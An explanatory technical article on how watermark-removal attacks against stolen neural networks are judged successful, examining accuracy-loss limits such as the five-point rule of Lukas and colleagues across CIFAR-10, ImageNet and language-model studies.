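# When watermark removal counts as success: the usefulness requirement on stolen models

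## Why a removal attack has to leave a useful model

An ownership watermark is a signal that a developer puts into a neural network to recognise copies of it later. Training a large network takes a great deal of data, computing and expert labour, but copying the finished file is easy, so developers want a way to show that a model offered by someone else is theirs. A thief who suspects a watermark will try to remove it before using the model. Researchers test watermarks by trying to remove them too, and their conclusions depend on how much worse the model can become before they no longer count the removal as a success.

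In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) marked image classifiers with a trigger set (secret inputs with preassigned answers). They used 100 abstract pictures, each with a random label, which the network learned alongside its ordinary training data. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the marked network gave the assigned label for every trigger picture, while an unmarked network did so for 7% of them. The mark hardly changed ordinary accuracy, which was 93.81% with it and 93.42% without. An owner can check a trigger set just by querying the network, whereas other schemes, which store a string of bits in the weights (the numbers that determine what the network does), require access to those weights.

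A fingerprint is a distinctive behaviour or property, natural or implanted, that an owner uses to recognise a model and its derivatives. Papers use the term differently. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for traits a model already has and calls everything implanted a watermark. It also points out that one paper calls secret prompts with preset replies "instructional fingerprinting" while another calls them "backdoor watermarking". Text watermarks are different because they identify generated text, not the model behind a suspect service, as *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) notes.

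The owner's test measures how well a suspect model's answers, or the bits extracted from it, match the expected ones. As *REFIT* (2019) states the rule, the owner declares the mark present if the match exceeds a decision threshold. If the threshold is low, innocent developers may be accused, and if it is very high, thieves can escape detection by changing the model slightly. In *SoK* (2021), a comparison of eleven watermarking schemes, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues found no method for setting thresholds in the papers they surveyed, so they estimated their own. For CIFAR-10, they generated 100 random keys per scheme, measured the match on 30 unmarked networks, and chose the level that an unmarked network would exceed with 5% probability. The resulting threshold was about 0.15 for the trigger set of Adi and colleagues and 0.58 for a scheme that stores bits in the weights, where an unmarked network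 gets roughly half the bits right by chance.

A removal attack is any procedure that turns the owner's marked model (the source model) into a derived model in which the test should no longer find the mark. Lukas and colleagues distinguish three broad kinds:

- Model modification alters the weights. The thief trains the network a little further (fine-tuning), sets some weights to zero (pruning) or stores them at lower precision (quantization).
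- Input preprocessing leaves the weights alone and changes what goes in, for instance by blurring each picture. The host of a language model can also refuse odd-looking prompts or interfere with the replies, and Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested both.
- Model extraction trains a new network on the source model's answers. No weights carry over, so the mark survives only if the new network learns it along with the task.

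### The two-part criterion

Erasing a watermark is easy if the model doesn't have to stay accurate. If an attacker replaces every weight in a ten-class classifier with a random number, the classifier will match about 10% of the trigger labels and 50% of the bit string, below the thresholds of 15% and 58%. This needs no data and takes seconds, but the classifier is then right only about 10% of the time. Adi and colleagues made the same point about setting all weights to zero, and their definition of a persistent mark disregards an attacker who submits a very inaccurate model.

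Even a plausible removal attack can leave a model of little use. *DAWN* (2019), which presents a scheme for marking models through their answers to queries, reports that fine-tuning could remove the mark from a derived model but lowered its test accuracy by a further 20–60%.

A success rate that ignores usefulness counts a removal attack as successful even if it ruins the model. Liu and colleagues define the success of a removal attack as one minus the true positive rate, which is the share of valid ownership claims that the test accepts. Replacing the model's weights with random ones would score close to 100% on that formula. Their survey includes a measure of lost utility, but it covers damage to the owner's model from watermarking, not damage to the stolen model from the attack.

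The remedy is to require two things at once. Let $S$ be the source model, $D$ the derived model, $m(D)$ the match in the owner's test, $\theta$ the decision threshold and $A$ the accuracy on ordinary test data. The attack succeeds if

$$m(D) < \theta \quad \text{and} \quad A(S) - A(D) \le L.$$

The stealing loss is $A(S) - A(D)$, in percentage points. Lukas and colleagues set the limit on this loss, $L$, at five points. Any attack that succeeds under a small $L$ also succeeds under a larger one. A smaller $L$ therefore makes a successful removal a stronger result and a mark's survival a weaker one.

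### Points, percentages and shares

In a hypothetical example, a source model classifies 90% of test pictures correctly. Two attacks erase its watermark, one leaving the model with 85.2% accuracy and the other with 83%.

| Loss limit | Lowest accuracy allowed | Derived model at 85.2% | Derived model at 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose at most 5 percentage points | 85% | success | failure |
| Lose at most 5% of the accuracy | 85.5% | failure | failure |
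| Keep at least 90% of the accuracy | 81% | success | success |

For a source model that scores 90%, "a 5% drop" could mean a floor of 85% or 85.5%, so an attack that leaves 85.2% would pass under one reading and fail under the other. The two floors differ by only half a point here, but the gap widens as the source model's score falls. For a model that scores 40%, a five-point loss leaves 35% and a relative loss of 5% leaves 38%. The ambiguity is therefore fairly harmless on CIFAR-10 but serious on hard benchmarks, where even good models may score low. A limit in points can also be surprisingly lax when the source model scores very high. Going from 90% to 85% raises the number of errors by half, while going from 99.5% to 94.5% multiplies it by eleven.

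Published figures can leave unclear whether a drop in accuracy is measured in percentage points or relative to the original accuracy. *ClearMark* (2023) describes an attempt to overwrite its mark that took accuracy from 89.10% to 79.25%, and says that erasing the mark lowers accuracy by at least 10%. The drop is 9.85 points, or 11.1% of the original accuracy, so it would be within a limit of ten points but over a limit of ten per cent. The paper also says that others usually accept a drop of about 3.5%, again without specifying the unit.

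### What a limit leaves open

A limit on accuracy loss needs a reference point as well as a unit. Lukas and colleagues measure the stealing loss from the marked model and separately record the embedding loss, which is the accuracy lost when the owner marks the model. The embedding loss was mostly about one point in their experiments, but it exceeded three for a scheme called DeepSigns on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with a thousand classes. If a thief could lose up to five points from that marked model, the stolen copy could end up more than eight points below an unmarked one. The same limit measured from the unmarked model would allow the thief to lose less than two points. Adi and colleagues use the unmarked model as the reference in their formal definition.

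*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) adopts the 5% limit from Lukas and colleagues and sets a floor of 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The floor depends on whether the 5% is counted in percentage points or as a relative loss, and on which network it is measured from. The marked network scored 86.0%, which gives a floor of 81.0% in points or 81.7% as a relative loss. The unmarked network scored 89.3%, which gives 84.3% or 84.8%. The 82% figure is closest to a relative loss from the marked network, although Lukas and colleagues count points.

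One of Bansal and colleagues' attacks, further training on deliberately distorted pictures, reduced the trigger-set match to 28%, below their 30% threshold, and lowered accuracy by 3.72 points. If that loss is measured from 86.0%, the resulting model's accuracy was about 82.3%. Judged on the trigger set alone, the attack succeeds under the 82% floor but fails under either floor based on the unmarked network's accuracy. A second version of their test, which uses the weights directly, still found a full match, so they did not count the mark as removed. Elsewhere, the paper sets the minimum accuracy for a model of similar quality at 80%, and they concede that choosing this minimum takes "some subjective judgement".

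Nasery and colleagues apply each attack to the base model, which has no fingerprint, and divide its average benchmark score under attack by its score without the attack. This normalized utility measures only the harm done by the attack. It leaves out any harm from the fingerprinting, even though the thief serves the fingerprinted model.

The choice of performance measure matters more for language models than for classifiers. Test accuracy suits a classifier because it does one task, but a language model does many, and the same change can barely affect its score on one benchmark while substantially lowering it on another. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) lists fine-tuning, quantization and pruning as "utility-preserving modifications" that a thief could make. *ACE-Compression* (2026) reports the effects of two of these on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model (anyone may download its parameters).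 One form of four-bit quantization lowered its score on broad exam questions from 88.2% to 87.0%, a relative loss of 1.4%, and its score on questions about knowledge tied to particular roles from 60.2% to 57.5%, a relative loss of 4.4%. If the limit were, say, a 3% relative loss, the quantized model would meet the usefulness requirement on the exam questions but not on the role questions. Pruning in a regular pattern cut the exam score to 63.1%, which few people would consider utility-preserving.

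With several tasks, the evaluator also has to decide whether the average or the worst one counts. Suppose a model scores 80, 80, 60 and 30 on four benchmarks, and an attack halves only the last score. The average falls from 62.5 to 58.75, so the model keeps 94% of its average score but only 50% of its score on the hardest task. We should expect such uneven damage. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026), forecasts based on each model's response to random damage had 44–46% less error than the assumption that all tasks decline alike. Nasery and colleagues, who average over four benchmarks, likewise observed that indiscriminately suppressing likely answers particularly harms factual recall.

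A worst-task rule is sensitive to noise. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a score of 30% has a standard error of about three points, so with enough benchmarks, one will show a sizeable drop by chance. The worst task may also be one that the thief's customers never use. Reporting the average alongside the individual scores seems safest, since readers can then apply their own rule.

### Limits without numbers

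Many papers state no exact limit on how much performance a stolen model can lose before a removal attack counts as a failure. Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, call a mark secure if removing it entails "a significant degradation on the quality of the host model". Aramoon, Chen and Qu (2021), in *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!*, want the thief to succeed "without sacrificing too much" and discount an attack that "drastically degrades" performance, which leaves a wide range between the two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) requires "comparable" test accuracy. The formal definition by Adi and colleagues uses an approximately-equal sign where a limit would go. They do ask how far a model can change and still be the owner's, but leave a theoretical answer to future work.

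Some recent papers still leave the acceptable loss of performance undefined. *DeepTracer* (2025) reports that its mark is robust as long as accuracy falls "within an acceptable range". *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) defines a pirated model as a copy that has undergone "performance-preserving" changes, so its robustness requirement does not cover a copy that has lost too much performance. Such claims are hard to refute, because whenever an attack removes the mark, the scheme's defender can reply that the attack did unacceptable damage to the model.

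### Cost and data

Training a new model from scratch also produces an accurate model without the watermark. Adi and colleagues exclude this case, as they do attacks that leave a useless model. A thief who can train an equally good model has no need to steal one. Most studies therefore limit the thief's resources and knowledge, as well as how much accuracy the model may lose.

Some papers limit the thief's computation. *Fine-tuning Is Not Enough* (2020) requires removal to take much less computation than training from scratch, because otherwise the thief would have no reason to steal the model. Bansal and colleagues compared eleven attacks and allowed one hour, roughly the time their network took to train. Other papers limit the thief's data. Lukas and colleagues recorded running times but did not limit them, and they let the thief have true labels for at most a third of the data. Aramoon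 and colleagues assume an expert thief with ample computing power but a dataset far smaller than the owner's.

An attack can meet one of these conditions and fail another. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) presents an attack that needs no true labels but takes as long as training a network. It would fail a limit on time but meet a limit on labelled data, and it is a real threat from a thief who has hardware but no labelled examples. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) treats lost utility as one item in an attack budget, along with training compute, access to data and knowledge of the watermark. This seems right, since a thief may well prefer an attack that loses four points of accuracy and takes an afternoon to one that loses one point and takes a month.

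For language models, the same condition appears as an assumption about what the thief cannot do. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) accepts that no mark can withstand someone who knows enough to train an unmarked model, and proves its guarantee only for adversaries who know less about high-quality text. Nasery and colleagues assume that the thief cannot run another language model of the same quality. A thief who could run one could use it to rephrase every reply, but would have had no reason to steal the marked model. The loss of quality a thief would tolerate therefore depends partly on the best model they could use instead.

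Some experiments give the attacker as much data or training as the owner had. Adi and colleagues allowed the same number of training examples and the same number of passes through them, and Bansal and colleagues allowed an equal amount of data. These are severe tests for a watermark to survive, but failing one is weaker evidence about theft in practice, because an attacker with those resources could have trained a comparable model without stealing anything.

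## The five-point limit on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The limit of five percentage points comes from a comparison that Lukas, Jiang, Li and Kerschbaum published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. Earlier papers had mostly tested a single watermarking scheme against a handful of attacks. Lukas and colleagues implemented eleven schemes, surveyed 29 attack methods, compared them all under common rules, and concluded that none of the schemes was robust. That conclusion depends very little on the five-point limit, but many of their results for individual attacks do depend on it.

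### The schemes and the source models

Seven of the eleven schemes use trigger sets. One uses the abstract images of Adi and colleagues. Content uses pictures with a white square in the corner, Noise uses pictures with added noise, and Unrelated uses pictures of a different subject. Frontier Stitching and Blackmarks use adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that mislead the network being marked. The seventh is the Jia scheme, described below. Of the remaining four schemes, Uchida, DeepMarks and DeepSigns store a message in the network's weights or internal activity. DAWN gives false answers to 1–2% of queries, so a copy trained on the answers learns those errors.

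The verdict on the Jia scheme is the most sensitive to the limit. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, observed that a network can learn a trigger set with neurons that ordinary pictures barely activate. A thief who trains a new network on the original's answers to ordinary pictures then copies the useful behaviour without the mark. Their scheme adds a term to the training objective that makes the network represent marked inputs much as it represents ordinary inputs of the class whose label they carry. Since the same neurons then process both kinds of input, removing the mark should also reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures.

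Jia and colleagues tested their watermarking scheme on small image collections and recorded speech, but not on ImageNet. Copies trained on the marked network's answers still gave the owner's chosen label for more than 38% of marked inputs on average, compared with under 10% for the earlier approaches. The case for the scheme relies on a usefulness requirement, because they argue that removing the mark would reduce accuracy so much that it would defeat the purpose of stealing the model.

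The source models of Lukas and colleagues scored 94.20% on CIFAR-10 and 75.48% on ImageNet. For most attacks that alter the weights, the owner had two thirds of the training images and the thief had the rest. For model extraction, Lukas and colleagues gave the thief all of the training images, labelled by the source model, because extraction needs a lot of data to produce an accurate network. The small accuracy losses they report for extraction therefore apply to a thief with a large supply of suitable images.

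### Deciding when a mark is gone

For ImageNet, the researchers estimated the decision thresholds from 20 publicly available networks of various designs, much as they did for CIFAR-10. The thresholds differ widely between schemes and sometimes between datasets. For the Jia scheme, the threshold is a 5% match on CIFAR-10 and a 16% match on ImageNet. One likely reason for the higher ImageNet threshold is that the marked pictures show tiger sharks labelled as hammerheads, and an unmarked network may confuse the two.

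To put all the schemes on one scale, they converted each match $x$ into a rescaled match, using the scheme's threshold $\theta$:

$$S(x) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{0.5x + 0.5 - \theta}{1-\theta}\right).$$

Rescaling maps a match exactly at the threshold to 0.5 and leaves a perfect match at 1. On ImageNet, a raw match of 30% becomes 0.58 for the Jia scheme, so the mark is still present. The Uchida scheme has a threshold of 58%, so the same raw match becomes 0.16 and the mark is gone.

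The accuracy a model loses when its watermark is removed also depends on the false-alarm rate, which is 5% here. A lower rate would require a higher threshold, so a thief would not need to weaken the mark as much.

### Where the five comes from

Lukas and colleagues call a derived model "well-trained" if it loses at most five points, but they give no reason for choosing five. When describing their CIFAR-10 results, they say that a loss under one point is no considerable loss of utility, but they don't argue the same for five points. In their guidelines for future studies, they ask researchers to derive a decision threshold, list the settings they tried, and report running times and the thief's data, but not to justify a loss limit.

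Lukas's doctoral thesis, *Analyzing Threats of Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2024), returns to the study and adds the permitted accuracy loss as a variable in the formal definition of an attack. The 2021 definition had no accuracy term, although the accompanying text required similar accuracy. The thesis sets the variable to five points, again without giving a reason. As printed, the new definition counts the owner's test as successful only when the loss stays within the limit, so an attack that ruined the model would count against the watermark. This is presumably an oversight, since the thesis elsewhere disregards attacks that lose more than five points.

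The same research group had used a stricter limit in an earlier paper. In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) required a derived model to score at least 85.55% on CIFAR-10. Their source model scored 89.30%, so the limit was 3.75 points. One of their attacks trained a new network on images from another dataset and reached 84.55%, a loss of 4.75 points. That network failed their requirement but would have met the later five-point limit.

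Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum cite a plot for the 85.55% floor. In it, the fingerprint match rises with the derived model's accuracy. This suggests one reason for a strict limit. A poor copy disagrees with the source model on many inputs, including the fingerprint inputs, so an attack could succeed under a lax limit just by copying badly.

Later researchers have adopted the method but not the five-point limit. *Neural Dehydration* (2023) uses the same thresholds and rescaling but requires the derived model to keep 90% of the original accuracy. *ChainMarks* (2025) sets the same 90% requirement and lowers the false-alarm rate to 1%.

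### The game between owner and thief

Most schemes and attacks have adjustable settings, such as the strength of the mark or the number of weights to prune. A scheme could look weak just because the researchers chose a bad setting for it. To avoid this, Lukas and colleagues tried several settings on each side and treated the choice as a game. An attack that leaves the mark in place or loses more than five points pays the thief nothing. A successful attack pays the derived model's test accuracy. The thief wants the highest payoff and the owner wants the lowest, so for owner settings $d$ and attack settings $a$ the outcome is

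$$\min_d \max_a V(d,a),$$

where $V(d,a)$ is the payoff. A scheme is robust if the owner has a setting against which every attack pays zero.

In the following hypothetical example, the marked network scores 94% under either of two owner settings, and the thief can choose between two attacks.

| | Owner's setting 1 | Owner's setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 93.2 | 0 (mark survives) |
| Attack B | 90.0 | 91.5 |

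The thief's best payoff is 93.2 against setting 1 and 91.5 against setting 2, so the owner chooses setting 2, and the study would report a loss of 2.5 points. If the limit were two points, attack B's payoff against setting 2 would be zero. Attack A already fails there, so the scheme would count as robust under that limit, but not under any limit of 2.5 points or more.

The same reasoning applies to any scheme. Let $\ell(d)$ be the smallest loss at which any tested attack erases the mark under setting $d$. The owner needs only one setting for which this loss is above the limit $L$, so

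$$\text{the scheme is robust} \iff L < \max_d \ell(d).$$

If the marked network is equally accurate under all settings, the owner lowers the thief's payoff most by choosing the setting with the largest $\ell(d)$. The loss at the outcome of the game is the limit at which the verdict changes, so we can recompute the verdict from the published losses without running the attacks again.

If the settings produce marked networks of different accuracy, the owner may prefer a setting with a slightly smaller loss because its network was less accurate to begin with. The true turning point can then exceed the reported loss by at most the difference in accuracy between the marked networks. This doesn't affect the Jia scheme on ImageNet, for which the researchers list only one setting.

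They call the outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its choice. But the formula describes a game in which the thief chooses an attack after seeing the owner's setting. In the example above, no pair of choices is stable. If the owner chooses setting 2, the thief prefers attack B. The owner would then prefer setting 1, the thief would switch to attack A, and the owner would return to setting 2.

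The order matters because the study assumes that the thief knows which scheme the owner used but not its settings. If the scheme has several settings, such a thief would have to choose an attack without knowing which would work best, and might lose somewhat more accuracy than the study reports.

### The verdict under other limits

On CIFAR-10, models marked with any of the schemes could be stolen with an accuracy loss of less than one point. On ImageNet, the loss was three points for the Jia scheme and at most two for the other ten. The table applies other limits to the ImageNet results, with relative limits converted into points using the source accuracy of 75.48%.

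| Loss limit on ImageNet | In points | Jia scheme | Other ten schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 90% of source accuracy | 7.5 | removed | removed |
| Five points | 5.0 | removed | removed |
| Lose at most 5% of source accuracy | 3.8 | removed | removed |
| Three points | 3.0 | removed | removed |
| Two and a half points | 2.5 | survives | removed |
| Lose at most 3% of source accuracy | 2.3 | survives | removed |
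| One point | 1.0 | survives | undecided |

The conclusion that "none is robust" therefore holds on both datasets at any limit of three points or more, including the five points chosen. On ImageNet, only the Jia scheme would count as robust at a limit between two and three points. Below two points, whether the other schemes count as robust depends on exactly how much accuracy is lost in removing each one, except for DeepSigns, which an attack can erase without any loss. On CIFAR-10, every scheme fails at any limit of one point or more.

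The edges of these ranges are slightly approximate because the published losses are round figures and the source accuracies differ, as mentioned above. Under a five-point limit, removing the Jia scheme's watermark would still count as a success if the loss were measured from the unmarked network. Adding the mark lowered accuracy by about one point and removing it lowered accuracy by another three, for a total of about four.

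The three-point drop from removing the Jia scheme's watermark could also change with further experiments. The researchers tested the scheme on ImageNet with a single setting and, because of memory limits, applied the entangling term to only one layer of the network. Removing a better-tuned version might cause a larger drop, while a better attack on the same version might cause a smaller one. Transfer learning was the only attack in their detailed comparison that succeeded against the scheme on ImageNet. In this attack, the thief takes a public network already trained on other pictures and trains it further on the source model's outputs. The public network used the ResNet-101 design, which is larger than the owner's ResNet-50 and may have helped keep the drop small.

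The three-point loss gives some support to the idea behind entangled watermarks, since removal reduced ImageNet accuracy more for this scheme than for any other. The support is limited because on CIFAR-10 a thief could remove the same kind of mark and lose less than one point of accuracy.

### Results for individual attacks

The overall verdict needs only one successful attack per scheme, so it doesn't matter how many others exceeded the limit. Exceeding it matters a great deal, however, when judging whether a particular attack works. When Lukas and colleagues compared the three broad kinds of attack, they disregarded attacks that reduced the model's accuracy by more than five points. A scheme can therefore pass as robust either because its mark survived or because the attack damaged the model too much.

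The counts below come from their scheme-by-scheme results for a selection of attacks.

| Attack | Schemes removed on CIFAR-10 | Schemes removed on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Strong regularization, then fine-tuning | 5 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Weight shifting | 7 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Retraining with the same network design | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Retraining with a different design | 10 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
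| Transfer learning | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Knockoff Nets | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Regularization pushes the weights far from their original values, then restores accuracy with further training. Weight shifting, which the researchers designed against schemes that embed watermarks in the weights, also perturbs the weights before further training. The two forms of retraining are model extraction attacks that start from an untrained network. The study's text says that transfer learning removed every watermark on CIFAR-10, but its detailed results show that DAWN survived, and the count for transfer learning follows the detailed results.

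The Knockoff Nets attack shows most clearly how the five-point limit can make a watermark count as robust. The thief trains a new network from scratch, using only the source model's outputs for images from a different dataset. Most watermarks survived this attack on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the researchers could not train an accurate network this way, and the study lists all ten schemes as robust.

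Low accuracy almost certainly explains three of the ten. Uchida, DeepMarks and DeepSigns store their marks in the source model's weights or internal activity, which a network trained from scratch doesn't inherit. The attack removed all three on CIFAR-10. It probably removed them on ImageNet too, but left a network too inaccurate for the removal to count as a success. A loose enough limit would change these three results from "robust" to "removed".

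No attack that altered the weights succeeded against the Jia scheme on ImageNet. This result also depends on the five-point limit, since an attack that erased the mark but lowered accuracy by six points would have counted as a failure. We can't recompute the result for a different limit from the published loss of three points, because that figure describes only the best attack of any kind, not the ones that the researchers discarded.

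Most of the attacks in the table removed fewer marks on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The researchers attribute this partly to attacks doing more damage to accuracy on ImageNet. If so, some of the apparent robustness comes from the usefulness requirement. A defender could still fairly count this as protection, since a thief gains little from a bad model. But unlike the protection from a mark that survives an attack, it would disappear if the thief could tolerate a larger loss of accuracy.

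The limit also affects how much data an attack appears to need. On CIFAR-10, the researchers found that a successful attack took about 5,000 unlabelled pictures with transfer learning and at least 20,000 with retraining. On ImageNet, it took at least 500,000 with either method. A derived model generally becomes more accurate as the thief trains it on more pictures, so a one-point limit would require more data and a ten-point limit less. These figures are a better guide to how much data it takes to get a model within five points of the original than to how much it takes to erase a watermark.

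A combined attack, transfer learning followed by label smoothing, removed all eleven watermarks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Label smoothing trains the network to give less confident answers. A thief who uses this combination doesn't need to know which of the eleven schemes the owner chose.

### What five points mean

A five-point drop in accuracy increases the error rate proportionally much more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls from 94.2% to 89.2%, and the error rate nearly doubles, from 5.8% to 10.8%. On ImageNet, accuracy falls from 75.5% to 70.5%, and the error rate rises by about a fifth, from 24.5% to 29.5%. For someone who has to check or correct the classifier's mistakes, the CIFAR-10 model has deteriorated much more.

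If the limit instead allowed a fifth more errors on both datasets, it would still be about five points on ImageNet but only 1.2 points on CIFAR-10. All eleven schemes would still fail on both, because the best attacks on CIFAR-10 lower accuracy by less than one point. A limit that allowed errors to nearly double would be about 21 points on ImageNet, leaving accuracy at around 54%. Many of the discarded attacks might then count as successes, but few people would accept such a model as an adequate copy.

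The Jia scheme's result also looks less exceptional when measured by the relative increase in errors. Removing its mark on ImageNet lowers accuracy by three points, at least three times the loss from removing any mark on CIFAR-10. But that loss raises the number of errors by about 12%, while a one-point loss on CIFAR-10, just above the reported range, would raise it by 17%. Some of the CIFAR-10 attacks may therefore have caused a larger relative increase in errors.

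The better measure depends on the purpose. If each correct answer earns the thief a fixed amount, the loss in points directly measures the lost income. The relative increase in errors is more informative when the main expense is dealing with mistakes. A limit in points is at least easy to reproduce, provided the study also reports the source accuracy.

The five-point limit looks lax for CIFAR-10 because it would let a thief steal a large network and end up with the accuracy of a small one. The CIFAR-10 source model was a large network, and a five-point loss would leave it at 89.2%. The much smaller ResNet-20 that Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum used as their source model scored 89.3% after ordinary training. The lax limit doesn't weaken the study's conclusion, since the best attacks on CIFAR-10 stayed well within it.

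### Forgetting a whole class

Overall accuracy can also hide damage to a single class. Lukas and colleagues noticed that with some schemes, including Content and Jia, the network may unlearn an entire class while the owner is adding the watermark. Both schemes add a small pattern to pictures from one class and train the network to give them the label of another. On ImageNet, Content trains the network to label tiger sharks with the pattern as stingrays, and the network might then mislabel ordinary tiger sharks too.

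On ImageNet, forgetting a class lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1%, which the researchers argue understates the harm. They recommend checking the drop in accuracy for each class separately. Their warning is about the owner's marking of the network, but the arithmetic is the same when a thief tries to remove the mark.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes. If they are equally common in the test set and the network classifies 75.48% of the images in each correctly, forgetting one class completely lowers its accuracy by 0.075 points. A derived model could forget 66 classes and lose slightly less than five points if its accuracy on the other 934 didn't change. It would satisfy the usefulness requirement but be useless to anyone who needed those 66 classes.

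On CIFAR-10, forgetting one of the ten classes would lower overall accuracy by about 9.4 points, so the model would fail the five-point limit. A model that lost half its accuracy on one class would still pass, because its overall accuracy would fall by only 4.7 points. The limit thus gives some protection against a forgotten class on CIFAR-10 and practically none on ImageNet, even though ImageNet is the more realistic test in other respects.

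Applying the five-point limit to each class separately would have the same noise problem as a worst-task rule. If each class had only 50 test pictures, many of the thousand classes would appear to fail by chance. A looser rule, such as allowing no class to lose more than half its accuracy, would tolerate most of this noise and still catch a class the model had forgotten.

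## Other limits for classifiers, from no loss to a tenth of accuracy

Researchers studying other removal attacks on image classifiers have accepted anything from no clear loss of accuracy to a loss of about ten points. To make these limits comparable, the table applies each one to a source model with 94.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, like the one Lukas and colleagues used in their study.

| Limit | Loss allowed, in points | Lowest accuracy allowed | Errors relative to the source model |
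|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 0 | 94.2% | the same |
| Lose at most 5% of the accuracy | 4.7 | 89.5% | 1.8 times |
| Lose at most five points | 5.0 | 89.2% | 1.9 times |
| Keep at least 90% of the accuracy | 9.4 | 84.8% | 2.6 times |
| Lose at most ten points | 10.0 | 84.2% | 2.7 times |

For this model, the 90% limit allows almost twice as much loss as the five-point limit. The gap shrinks for less accurate models, because the 90% limit allows a loss of one tenth of the source model's accuracy. The two limits are equal at a source accuracy of 50%, and below that the 90% limit is stricter.

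### Changes that cost nothing

The strictest requirement comes from work on white-box tests, in which the owner inspects a network's weights or internal activity as well as its outputs. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* sets two main constraints on the thief. Removing the mark must not take more resources than training a network from scratch, and there must be "no clear decrease" in the network's usefulness. The paper doesn't define a clear decrease, but its attack leaves every output unchanged, so it meets the usefulness requirement under any definition.

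The simplest change of this kind is to reorder the hidden units, the small computing elements between a network's input and output. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. If two units in a layer swap places and take their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. A network with one hidden layer computes

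$$f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold the weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants, and $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately. Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the units. The reordered network computes

$$W_2 P^{\top} \sigma(P W_1 x + P b_1) + b_2 = W_2 P^{\top} P\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = f(x),$$

because $P^{\top}$ undoes the reordering. A layer of 64 units has about $10^{89}$ possible orders, and the outputs are the same for all of them.

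Some white-box tests fail on the reordered network because they depend on the position of each weight. In the Uchida scheme, each bit of the owner's message is the sign of a sum of weights multiplied by secret coefficients. Suppose the coefficients are 1, −1 and 1, and the weights of three units are 0.8, 0.1 and −0.3. The sum is 0.4, so the bit is 1. After the first two units swap places, the sum is −1.0 and the bit is 0. After a thorough reordering, roughly half the bits would be wrong, as in an unmarked network. Reordering doesn't affect trigger sets, because the network still gives the same answer to every input, including the triggers.

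*Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* tests an attack on nine white-box schemes. The attack includes reordering, but its main step adds units whose combined effect on the output is zero. It left accuracy unchanged at 91.55% for the Uchida scheme on CIFAR-10, 89.94% for DeepSigns on the same data, and 55.05% for a scheme on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes. Two of the nine networks generate pictures or captions, so a five-point limit on lost classification accuracy can't apply to them, but their quality scores didn't change either.

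Most of the owners' tests could not run on the altered networks because the layers were no longer the expected size. The researchers gave the owner a simple repair, which discards units with small weights until the size is right. Most of the watermarks still failed the test, usually after the thief had added fewer than 5% extra units. One scheme, which hides its message in the pattern of pruned weights, survived after the repair.

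The attack has a stealing loss of zero, so it meets the usefulness requirement even at the strictest limit, $L = 0$. A limit on computation wouldn't help much either, since the attack involves no training. A better test does help. The researchers found that an owner who still has the original marked network can use it to find the added units, remove them and recover the mark, so the attack hides the mark more than it erases it.

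### Where the 90% limit changes the verdict

Attacks on trigger sets have to change the network's answers, so they usually reduce accuracy somewhat. The attack in *Neural Dehydration* reconstructs inputs resembling the trigger set from the stolen network, then trains the network to forget them. The researchers tested it on ten schemes under the 90% limit. They say they chose a looser limit than Lukas and colleagues because their thief has much less data, typically 2% of the training set rather than a third.

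Their CIFAR-10 source models scored between 91.2% and 94.1%. The published accuracies are detailed enough to recount the successes under other limits.

| Thief's data | Match below threshold | Keeps 90% | Loses at most 5 points | Loses at most 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 labelled training pictures | 10 of 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 2,000 unlabelled pictures from another dataset | 9 of 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
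| None (five schemes tested) | 5 of 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

With labelled pictures, two schemes change from "removed" to "robust" under the five-point limit. Removing the watermark of Adi and colleagues lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 86.0%, and removing that of a scheme called Mark lowered it from 94.0% to 88.5%. A relative limit of 5% would also change Frontier Stitching, where accuracy fell from 93.0% to 88.1%, and a scheme called EW, where accuracy would be less than a tenth of a point below the floor. That would leave six successful removals.

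With unlabelled pictures, the paper counts nine successes, but one of them narrowly fails the paper's own criterion of keeping 90% of the original accuracy. The EW network's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 83.5%, just below the required 83.6%. Frontier Stitching and Mark pass the 90% limit in this setting but fail the five-point limit, with losses of 6.8 and 7.0 points. With no data, only the verdict on the Noise scheme changes under the five-point limit, because the loss was 5.5 points.

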